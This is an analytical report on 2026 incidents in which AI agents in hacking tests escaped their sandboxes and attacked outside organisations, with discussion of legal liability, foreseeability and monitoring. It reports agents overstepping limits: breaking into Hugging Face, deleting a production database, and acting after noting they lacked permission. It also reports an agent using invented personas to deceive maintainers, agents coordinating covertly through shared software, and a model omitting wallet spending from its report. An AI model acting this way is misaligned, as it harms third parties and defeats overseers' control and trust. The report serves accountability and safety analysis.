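The choice of victim is more useful for telling espionage from an accident than for telling ordinary crime from one. The Russian-linked group targeted people and companies connected with Ukraine's defence. Many criminals instead search the internet for any organisation with a weakness and decide afterwards what its data is worth. A company they attack may be a victim of chance, like the company whose name resembled that of a fictional test target.

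Malicious actors routinely conceal what they do. The hacktivist used only stolen keys for a month, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. Evaluators did not plan to conceal their work, and their records made it possible to reconstruct the accidents months later, but their agents were less open. The AISI agent used invented people to hide its involvement. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet during a coding task and left this out of its report.

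A misuse classifier is an obstacle to a criminal, who gains nothing from improving it. Evaluators switch it off only to take a measurement, and after the accidents they added other protections. A ban is therefore a sensible response to a criminal but not to most evaluators, who can change the test instead. However, changing the test may not be enough when an agent searches for a way past a barrier on its own.

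A malicious actor has every reason to continue after a failure. The criminal who wanted an unreleased Claude model tried one approach after another, and the Russian-linked group used agents to rework its malware whenever security products detected it. Evaluators mostly paused their tests once they recognised the harm, although OpenAI had resumed its own in early July before it understood how serious the problem was. The agents in these tests, however, persisted much as a determined attacker would.

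Disclosure looks like the clearest difference between malicious actors and evaluators. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates put stolen data on a public website to make a victim pay, whereas OpenAI informed Hugging Face and published its role within about two days of tracing the attack to its own agents. But evaluators can't disclose accidents they haven't noticed, and some of Anthropic's went unnoticed for months. The comparison also favours evaluators because any that discovered an accident and kept silent would not appear in the public record.

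### The victim's side

A victim cannot see most of these differences during the attack. Hugging Face treated OpenAI's agents as an unknown intruder and went to the police. The AISI agent targeted GitHub maintainers with the kind of deception they might expect from a criminal.

Accidents can resemble deliberate attacks outside hacking tests too. Kovacs also reports that OpenAI models asked to look up public data broke into live systems and took non-public records. The owner of such a system has to find out how the intruder got in, replace credentials and perhaps warn customers, whatever the intruder's purpose.

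The victim of an accidental attack may be better off afterwards than the victim of a deliberate one. An evaluator can explain what its agent took, hand over records of the attack and delete the copied data, while a criminal may sell the data or return to steal more. But the evaluator can only help if it finds out about the attack and contacts the victim, and Anthropic could not at first reach every victim.

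## Carelessness and legal responsibility for unintended harm

Most computer crimes depend on what the defendant wanted or knew, so a criminal court would treat an evaluator whose AI agent went out of bounds and copied a shop's records differently from a thief. Claims for compensation depend less on intent and knowledge, so an evaluator who has committed no crime may still have to pay for the damage.

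### Five grades of fault

US lawyers often grade fault using the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Its four grades are purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A blameless accident, which happens even though everyone took reasonable care, falls below negligence.

The furniture-maker test with the open internet link can illustrate all five. The link, the agent and the loss of a real shop's records are the same in every row of the table. The rows differ only in what the manager knew before the test, except that in the first row the manager also has a different aim.

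| Grade | What the manager knew before the test |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The link was open, and the manager wanted the shop's records |
| Knowledge | The link was open, and the agent had entered the shop's server in every trial run |
| Recklessness | An engineer had warned of a serious chance that the link was open |
| Negligence | A supplier had just rewired the network, which would have prompted a careful tester to look for new links |
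| Blameless accident | Every recent check had found the network closed, and there was no sign of a change |

Recklessness also depends on the manager's reasons. A manager who ignores the engineer to meet a release date is reckless. One who runs the same test to help stop an attack on a hospital may have a good enough reason, although the shop faces the same danger.

Criminal law usually leaves negligence to the civil courts because a negligent manager may never have noticed the danger. Krueger complains that the word "accident" excuses developers who should have known better. This complaint is about the last two rows, which the word does not distinguish.

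In a company, the relevant knowledge may be split among several people. One engineer might know that the link is open and another that the agent attacks whatever it can reach, but they don't talk to each other. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to do this. The question could matter for OpenAI, because its employees each saw part of the problem before the attack on Hugging Face.

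### Careless users and "reasonably foreseeable misuse"

Most careless actors never run a hacking test. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies and was using the agent. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes.

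The agent found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held both the live data and the recent backups. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the agent had found an access token, and that PocketOS had not realised the token allowed deletion. The Verge advises caution about the details, since some of them come from the chatbot's explanation. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours. PocketOS eventually recovered its data.

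PocketOS did not know what the token could do, so its fault was negligence at most. It had left a powerful token where an agent could find it, and its backups could be deleted along with the original data. But in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, lifeof_jer, blames "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors". A vendor that issues tokens that can do more than its customers expect may be careless too. The rental companies that could not reach their bookings had no part in these decisions.

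The EU's AI Act calls some cases of this kind "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means using an AI system outside its intended purpose in a way that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) drew on the same phrase when the Act was still a draft.

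This definition does not require malice. Suppose a vendor's instructions tell customers to give a coding agent only limited credentials, and a hurried customer leaves a master key where the agent can access it. Under the Act, that would be misuse if the vendor could have foreseen it, but it is accident risk as the term is used elsewhere in this report, because the customer intended no harm.

The definition matters because the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess such behaviour in advance. A provider cannot excuse itself just by saying that the customer ignored the manual. However, "high-risk" covers uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, so it usually excludes ordinary coding agents. The Act also exempts most testing done before a product reaches the market, which includes much of evaluators' work.

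### The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Orin Kerr's *Cybercrime's Scope* (2003) describes unauthorised access as the "basic building block" of most such laws, which add further requirements to create separate crimes. The table lists the elements of the Act's broadest offence, obtaining information from a computer, and applies them to the furniture-maker test.

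| Element | What a prosecutor must prove | The furniture-maker test |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The defendant accessed a computer | The agent did, on the evaluator's behalf |
| Intention | The access was intentional | Clear for purpose, arguable for knowledge, doubtful or absent for the rest |
| Authorisation | The defendant had no permission, or exceeded it | The shop never gave permission |
| Protected computer | The computer was used in, or affected, interstate or foreign commerce or communication | True of almost any machine on the internet |
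| Result | The defendant obtained information | The agent copied the records |

Three further offences concern damage. The text of the Act on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, sets a different mental state for each.

| Offence | State of mind about entry or transmission | State of mind about damage | Usual maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional damage | Knowingly sends code or a command | Intends it | 10 years |
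| Reckless damage | Intentionally accesses without permission | Reckless | 5 years |
| Damage and loss | Intentionally accesses without permission | None required | 1 year |

The two longer prison terms require a serious result, such as losses of at least $5,000 or damage to ten computers within a year. "Damage" means harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems. If the agent only copied the shop's records, it arguably caused no damage in this sense. Claude Opus 4.7 caused damage when it deleted a user's account at a real company.

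Under the Act, recklessness applies only to the damage, and only if the defendant intended the access. Congress required intentional access in 1986, when it replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in several offences. The Senate Judiciary Committee said it did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. The committee had in mind people who stumble into somebody else's files, especially those with permission to use the same machine.

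An evaluator who believes a sandbox is closed is in much the same position as those people, although the consequences can be far worse. Anthropic's staff thought their tests had no internet access, so they could hardly have intended to enter anyone's systems.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), writing for the law firm Ballard Spahr in *AI Gone Rogue*, nevertheless see a plausible case for prosecution under the reckless-damage offence. They argue that a company may be reckless if it disables safeguards, gives a capable model hacking tasks and leaves it connected to outside networks. Their argument seems incomplete, because recklessness about damage does not establish the missing intention to access.

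The precedents they cite have the same gap. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim that a remote software update had damaged a car. The manufacturer had not meant to cause damage, but it had meant to reach the car, whereas OpenAI did not mean its agents to reach Hugging Face.

A prosecutor who cannot prove intention directly might argue wilful blindness, which Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) discusses. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that people count as knowing a fact if they believe it is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. A manager who expects the link to be open and forbids anyone to check would meet that test. But wilful blindness is a substitute for knowledge, and the Act's access offences require intention, so the prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that it is enough.

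Alston & Bird divides the cases by what the user told the agent. If the user orders a break-in, the agent is a tool and the intent is the user's. If the instructions are vague, much depends on whether a break-in was foreseeable. The hardest case to prosecute is one where the agent does something nobody anticipated, although earlier warnings or disabled safety controls would make prosecution easier.

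A court has already applied the Act to an AI agent in a civil dispute. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser agent shopped on Amazon using customers' passwords with their consent. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, largely because the access continued after Amazon withdrew permission. As of late July 2026, the order was on hold during an appeal. The case is less useful for judging a sandbox failure because Perplexity knew its agent was accessing Amazon.

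### How the Hugging Face case differs from the Morris worm

In August 2026 the security expert Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Act. "How is this different from the Morris Worm?" he wrote. "That was also an experiment that escaped the lab."

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell in 1988 when he wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to expose weak security. He did not want the worm to crash anything, so he limited how often it would copy itself onto a machine that already had it. But he set the limit badly, and machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or froze. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more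 than $53,000.

When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access, but the court disagreed. The 1984 version of the law put a mental state before both the access and the damage, but the 1986 version put "intentionally" only before the access. The judges inferred from this change that Congress meant the word to apply only to the access. Another federal appeals court reached a similar result in *United States v. Sablan* in 1996, as Kerr notes. Congress has since rewritten the damage offences into the three in the table, but two of them still require intent only for the access.

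The answer to Schneier is that Morris released his experiment onto the open network; it did not escape from a lab. He used a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to disguise where it came from, and he had built it to enter computers on which he had no account. Only the damage went beyond his plan. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, were supposed to stay in a sandbox, and the company had no plan for them to enter any outside computer.

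Under the Morris precedent, OpenAI could not escape liability by showing that it wanted no damage. But the precedent also makes the prosecutor's case harder, because the prosecutor would have to prove that somebody intended the access. In 1988, the design of Morris's worm showed that intent. One reader of Schneier's blog made nearly the same point, replying that the OpenAI case "looks more like recklessness" and that the Act was not meant for this.

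OpenAI's position weakened over the summer. By 7 July it knew that agents had taken over the software meant to contain them, and it restarted the tests anyway. That may well have been reckless, but the Act has no offence of reckless access. Even a manager who is sure that an agent can escape its sandbox does not necessarily intend it to break into any company.

The case would be very different if a court treated the agents' reasoning as OpenAI's own. Some agents wrote that they had no permission to touch Hugging Face and then did so anyway, which is very clear evidence of intention. Companies are commonly held criminally liable based on what their employees do and think at work. But an AI agent is not an employee, and Alston & Bird found no criminal case under the Act about autonomous hacking by AI.

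### The UK Computer Misuse Act

Similarly, under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if they know the access is unauthorised. They need not succeed in gaining access. The maximum sentence is two years.

In the furniture-maker test, the manager causes a computer to perform a function by starting the agent, and the agent's access to the shop is unauthorised. Liability under section 1 then depends on whether the manager intended that access and knew that the shop had not allowed it. A manager in the "purpose" row clearly did. In the "knowledge" row, a jury could probably find intention, since English courts let jurors infer it when a defendant realised that a result was virtually certain. The reckless and negligent managers fall outside section 1.

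Section 3 looks more promising for a prosecutor because it covers recklessness. It applies to a person who does an act in relation to a computer, knowing that the act is unauthorised, and either intends to impair a computer or its data or is reckless about doing so. The maximum sentence is ten years. "Doing an act" includes causing one, but starting a test on one's own machines is authorised. The agent's work on the shop's server is unauthorised, but a manager who only suspected that it might happen did not know of it. As in the US Act, recklessness about damage matters only if the defendant has already done something they knew was forbidden.

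Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) identifies this as a possible gap in the Act, which Parliament passed long before agents could find and exploit flaws on their own. The London law firm asks whether, and when, it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm to computers. A crime of reckless release would cover the manager who ignored the engineer, but a crime of negligent release would go much further and could expose a small research group to prosecution for one overlooked setting.

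The table gives each manager's likely legal position, assuming the agent only copied records. No court in either country has considered these positions in a case where an AI agent left a test.

| Manager's state of mind | US access offence | UK section 1 | Civil negligence claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Yes | Yes | Claims for deliberate wrongs fit better |
| Knowledge | Arguable | Probably | Yes, if the loss qualifies |
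| Recklessness | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if the loss qualifies |
| Negligence | No | No | Yes, if the loss qualifies |
| Blameless accident | No | No | No |

### Negligence and defective products

To win a negligence claim, the shop would have to show that the evaluator owed it a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable tester, and so caused a loss for which the law gives compensation. US courts sometimes judge the standard with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. A precaution is reasonable if

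burden of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a full check of the sandbox costs $2,000 and cuts the chance of a break-in from 3 per cent to 0.5 per cent over a series of tests. If a break-in would cost outsiders $400,000, the check prevents $10,000 of expected harm, so skipping it is negligent. In practice nobody knows these probabilities very well beforehand, so lawyers also compare the defendant with others in the field.

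Barrett and colleagues expected courts and insurers to treat reasonable use of NIST's guidance on AI risk as part of due care. Courts and insurers could treat the advice from NIST, NSA and CISA to state a test's limits clearly the same way, at least for tests that took place after the agencies published it. An evaluator could be found careless for skipping a check even if its competitors had skipped it too, which is one way the law can counter structural risk. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court found tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked working radios, even though most of the industry lacked them too. The court reasoned that a whole trade can be slow to take a sensible precaution.

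For a victim like Hugging Face, the hardest part of a negligence claim may be the type of loss, because many courts restrict such claims for purely financial harm, such as the cost of investigating a break-in. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows victims to recover these costs if they exceed $5,000, but only from someone who has violated the Act, so intention matters here too. The Act also rules out civil claims for "the negligent design or manufacture" of hardware or software.

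Product liability avoids some of these problems because a claimant must prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Claimants already combine it with negligence in suits over AI products. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* describes a suit against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. They allege both strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn.

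Strict liability is a poor fit for testing accidents because it generally applies to a product that somebody has sold or supplied. The research model that attacked Hugging Face had never been on the market. PocketOS was a customer, but businesses that lose only money or data usually have to rely on their contracts, which vendors tend to write in their own favour. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. However, it compensates only individuals, and covers their lost data only if they did not use it for professional purposes.

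### California's ban on the autonomy defence

Under a California law, AB 316, defendants cannot answer any of these claims by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant.

If a car rental company sued over the PocketOS outage in California, AB 316 would prevent PocketOS and Anthropic from arguing in their defense that the agent acted on its own. The rental company would still have to prove the rest of its case, and the defendants could argue that they took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly to blame. AB 316 therefore does not make developers automatically liable for what their agents do. As a state law on civil claims, it also has no effect on the federal crime of hacking.

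### Whether the first disclosures made later accidents foreseeable

Both negligence and recklessness depend on what an evaluator could have foreseen. Lowenstein Sandler, another US law firm, expects the main question after an incident to be "Who knew, and when?"

After OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures in July 2026, an evaluator should now know that containment can fail, and that an agent with a hacking task may then attack third parties. Lowenstein Sandler concludes that the risk is "no longer hypothetical", and Mishcon de Reya thinks the next organisation will find it harder to plead ignorance. An evaluator that knew of the disclosures and changed nothing might even be reckless, because it went ahead despite knowing the danger.

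The objection is that the incidents had little in common except their outcome, and that most happened too early for a disclosure in July to have served as a warning. OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw, Irregular's tests had an open connection, and AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. A company that rushed to fix a flaw like OpenAI's would not have found an open connection like Irregular's. Anthropic's four incidents go back to January and April, before any July disclosure. AISI's test began only four days after OpenAI's announcement.

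The point about dates is decisive for the early cases, but the point about mechanisms is weaker. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps, and a boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but the House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children play. Liability required the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happened.

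Whether an accident was foreseeable then depends largely on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. The description "a hacking agent without classifiers may attack an outsider if it can reach the internet" fits all of the cases and is specific enough to act on, whereas "AI may hurt somebody" is too vague for an evaluator to know what to check. Under the more specific description, accidents in tests from August 2026 onwards were foreseeable, and AISI had at least a few days' notice.

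For earlier accidents, the better evidence of fault is what each evaluator had seen in its own tests. OpenAI had several warnings of its own between May and July, and these are better evidence of its fault than anything another company published. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* argues that we should expect, and even welcome, incidents like this one as technology grows more complicated. Such commentary makes these accidents harder to excuse, because if a reasonable tester should expect them, the tester should also prepare for them.

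Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, along with the risks and the person who approved it, because a documented analysis can defeat a charge of recklessness. The same document would also prove that the company knew of the danger, so it mainly protects a company that acted on what it found. A company that avoids keeping records risks an accusation of wilful blindness.

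### Lawsuits, investigations and reporting duties since August 2026

As of early December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have charged an evaluator over the testing incidents. A federal executive order of 2 June directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but it did not change what counts as a crime.

In the main lawsuit, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, cites CNBC's view that this is apparently the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

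LASST relies on California's computer-crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else's access to it. This wording fits the facts better than the federal Act's because "causes" can include starting an agent, and wilful blindness can satisfy "knowingly" more easily than "intentionally". Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports the allegation that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The complaint also uses AB 316 to counter any defence that the agents acted alone.

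LASST's best evidence is that OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering the takeover. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* puts OpenAI's alleged knowledge at the centre of the case. But knowing that agents are out of control inside a test is different from knowing that they will enter another company's servers. The complaint also lists attacks on RubyGems, a public software registry, and on Australian government websites. Those attacks came to light only after July, so they help to show a pattern but not necessarily what OpenAI knew at the time.

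LASST was not a victim of the attack. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the group sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and had to show an injury of its own. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours of work to brief regulators and the public. The claim has some chance, because the state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in a case brought by a doctors' association against the insurer Aetna. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, the "obvious potential plaintiff", had not.

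The suit seeks a court order rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without permission, including through its agents. It might stop OpenAI from restarting a test after a serious warning, but it would do little about an open connection nobody had noticed.

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). In September, Senator Josh Hawley began an inquiry and called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless", though his use of the word is not a legal finding (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Delaware's Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier, then issued an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following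 Hugging Face hack*).

Duties to report incidents vary by state. In mid-September, Merken and Scarcella's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026) found no broad US requirement for developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. In October, AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) described a new federal duty to report security incidents, with no clear penalties, but its muddled account is weak evidence that a binding rule exists. The state laws are firmer, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as having enacted incident reporting for the most powerful models.

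New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident". According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a catastrophic risk involves more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, and a loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-ins of 2026 physically hurt nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so most would probably not qualify.

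California's law, in force since January 2026, also covers cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An ordinary configuration error that exposes a small company's database would not meet that test either.

New York's reports are also exempt from the state's public records law. Confidentiality may encourage developers to be frank, but other evaluators will not learn from the reports unless the state or the developer publishes the details. If the details stay unpublished, an evaluator can hardly be at fault for failing to act on a warning in them.

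## Whether good intentions make accidents less likely

It seems natural to expect fewer accidents from people who want to prevent harm. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Well-meaning actors care about harm to other people.
2. Caring about harm leads them to take precautions.
3. The precautions work.
4. Nothing about their work cancels the gain.

If two firms run the same hacking test on the same model and only one cares whether the agent reaches a stranger's server, that firm should have fewer accidents, as long as its precautions work at all. But an evaluator, a thief and an office worker do different work, and riskier work can cancel the benefit of being careful. The evaluator could therefore be the most careful of the three and still have the most accidents.

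### What evaluators worry about

An organisation's sacrifices are better evidence of its intentions than its statements, because anyone can claim to care. In the spring of 2026, before it knew of any testing accidents, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. It also froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the OpenAI case, notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after the accidents.

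In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a critic, Nathan Calvin, with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology requests very strictly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the decisions were costly but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. Calvin's list of failures included a letter to Congress, later walked back, in which Anthropic blamed the testing incidents on misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter better. A company that cares about harm also cares about its reputation, and after an accident the two concerns can conflict.

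Evaluators probably care about preventing harm, but they may be focusing on the wrong kind. They test models because they worry about what criminals could do with them, and before July 2026 they worried much less about harm from the tests themselves. Anthropic said that a cyber range may appear low-risk because nothing inside it is real. The company undertook its spring security drive because attackers might steal its models and because it was using more agents internally. It later admitted that the drive had missed evaluations, especially those in third-party environments.

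### Precautions before and after an accident

Evaluators did a lot once they knew something was wrong. Anthropic voluntarily searched its tests, found three incidents within a day and notified the affected organisations three days later. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert. It also told GitHub before publishing anything and began auditing past tests for similar behaviour.

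A quick shutdown limits the damage, a prompt notice lets the victim replace stolen passwords, and disclosure may help other evaluators avoid the same mistake. But these steps all came after an accident, so they could not have made the first one less likely. The chance of a first accident depended on what evaluators did beforehand, which was less impressive.

Anthropic acknowledged that carefully checking every internet connection before its tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. AISI had written guidelines on sandboxing, and said in August that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except cyber ranges, where agents have the most dangerous tasks. Some of Anthropic's affected runs took up nearly half of even a 72-hour turnaround at Irregular, which would leave a firm on that schedule little time to investigate an odd result.

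A lack of precautions is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let its run continue, because its monitoring tool had raised an alert and staff had found that agents were using shared software both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network.

A responder in that position should stop the run if

chance of harm × size of harm > cost of stopping

For example, if stopping costs $50,000 and an escape would cost outsiders $5 million, the responder should stop whenever the chance of an escape exceeds 1 per cent. Good intentions lead the responder to count the outsiders' losses, which a selfish responder would ignore, but they do little to improve the estimate of the chance. That estimate is especially difficult in a hacking test, where attacks are part of the task.

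OpenAI now expects the teams that receive an alert to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This should help even when responders underestimate the danger, as long as they admit some doubt. Anthropic had a similar problem in training, where human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms and left faulty tasks in use.

### How long the accidents went unnoticed

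A precaution that fails to prevent an accident can still reveal it quickly. The table shows how long each of four cases lasted before the evaluator recognised what had happened.

| Case in 2026 | Start | Recognised | Delay | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January incident | January | August | About seven months | September |
| Anthropic, earliest run in its July report | April | 24 July | About three months | 30 July |
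| OpenAI, break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Nine days | 21 July |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Three days | 4 August |

AISI's one-hour response counts from the alert, by which time its agents had been targeting outsiders for about three days.

OpenAI was slow to suspect its own agents. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected any OpenAI data. The alert that led OpenAI to discover its agents' role came two days later, and concerned an attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken even longer to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

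For comparison, the security firm Mandiant reported in *M-Trends 2025* that intruders in the cases it investigated had spent a median of 11 days in a network before anyone detected them. OpenAI and AISI took slightly less time to detect their incidents, and Anthropic took much longer. But the evaluators had an advantage over ordinary victims because they held transcripts of what their agents had done, so Anthropic could have found its January incident at any time by reading the right transcript.

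Long delays in noticing accidents also make further accidents more likely. If someone had noticed Anthropic's January incident within a week, engineers might have checked Irregular's other environments before April. The problem is not limited to hacking tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own document, notes that Anthropic had overlooked a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers for eleven months.

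Better monitoring should shorten these delays. OpenAI believes that its new monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. But a separate monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the environment as simulated on the basis of the model's reasoning. Both companies tested their monitors on accidents they already understood, so the monitors may perform worse on new ones.

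### What the accident rates can show

Anthropic's July review found six affected runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. That sounds reassuringly rare, but evaluators run a lot of tests. If every run were independent and had the same chance of an accident, the chance of at least one affected run in 20,000 would be

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 57 per cent

The runs were not independent. Four of the six runs with accidents came from a single test, in which the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Every run of that test had the same matching name and the same open connection, so if one run had an accident, the others were more likely to have one too. Most of the other tests may have had no open connection. As an arbitrary example, if only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had one, the accident rate would be 1 in 167 among those runs and close to zero among the rest.

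It may therefore be better to count incidents than runs, and the table shows how much the choice matters. Two of its rows add the January incident, which the first search missed, but nobody has published a matching total of runs.

| What is counted | Rate per run reviewed | Chance of at least one in 20,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Six affected runs | 1 in 23,500 | 57% |
| Seven affected runs, with January | 1 in 20,100 | 63% |
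| Three incidents | 1 in 47,000 | 35% |
| Four incidents, with January | 1 in 35,300 | 43% |

Even these figures are too precise, because three incidents are so few that chance alone could put the observed rate far from the true one. A standard 95 per cent range for the 35 per cent figure runs from about 8 to 71 per cent. The rate also depends on which total is used. Anthropic's later search covered about 481 million transcripts, and dividing seven by that number gives 1 in 69 million. But many of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking, so the lower rate would not mean that hacking tests had become safer.

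AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12. This is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's rate, but the ratio doesn't measure relative carelessness. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI deliberately allowed internet access in every run, which was its standard practice for cyber tests at the time but no longer is. All 122 runs used the same difficult challenge, some had a faulty prompt, and later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

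The two organisations also counted different things. Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, while AISI counted runs with any action outside the test's scope. AISI's figure therefore includes a failed attempt to deceive a GitHub maintainer. Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found models exploiting sandbox misconfigurations without compromising anything outside the sandbox, but it did not include these near-misses in its total.

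These problems will also make it hard to tell whether the new precautions work. Even if runs were independent, an evaluator would need about 70,000 accident-free runs to be 95 per cent confident that the accident rate had fallen below 1 in 23,500. If accidents cluster, the evaluator would need more.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Sociologists have long argued about whether careful organisations can avoid accidents in dangerous work. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of a study of the Three Mile Island accident, Charles Perrow argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however hard its operators try. A system is complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if each step follows quickly from the last, with little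 chance to pause and work out what is wrong. Perrow also argued that extra safety devices can add to the complexity.

OpenAI's tests were complex. The company had provided the shared package software partly as a safety measure, so that agents would not have to contact the public internet directly. The agents used this software to communicate with each other and then to get out of the test environment.

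The tests were much less tightly coupled than a nuclear reactor, whose fuel stays hot after the operators shut it down. An evaluator can stop a test and lose little except time. OpenAI had two weeks between its first alert and the break-in at Hugging Face, and AISI needed an hour to stop its runs. The Foundation for American Innovation called the OpenAI case a "normal accident", but the term only partly fits because it describes failures in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.

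Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that seemed to have fewer accidents than Perrow's theory would predict, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their work became known as high-reliability theory. These organisations train constantly, have people check each other's work, and let whoever sees a danger act on it regardless of rank. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe a sailor who reported losing a tool on a carrier's deck, where it could have wrecked an engine. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the sailor received a commendation the next day.

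On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had stronger evidence of danger than a missing tool, but the run continued. The 30-minute rule is closer to the carrier's practice. But a carrier's crew repeats similar operations for years, while evaluators face a new model every few months. AISI's judgement about internet access became outdated for this reason.

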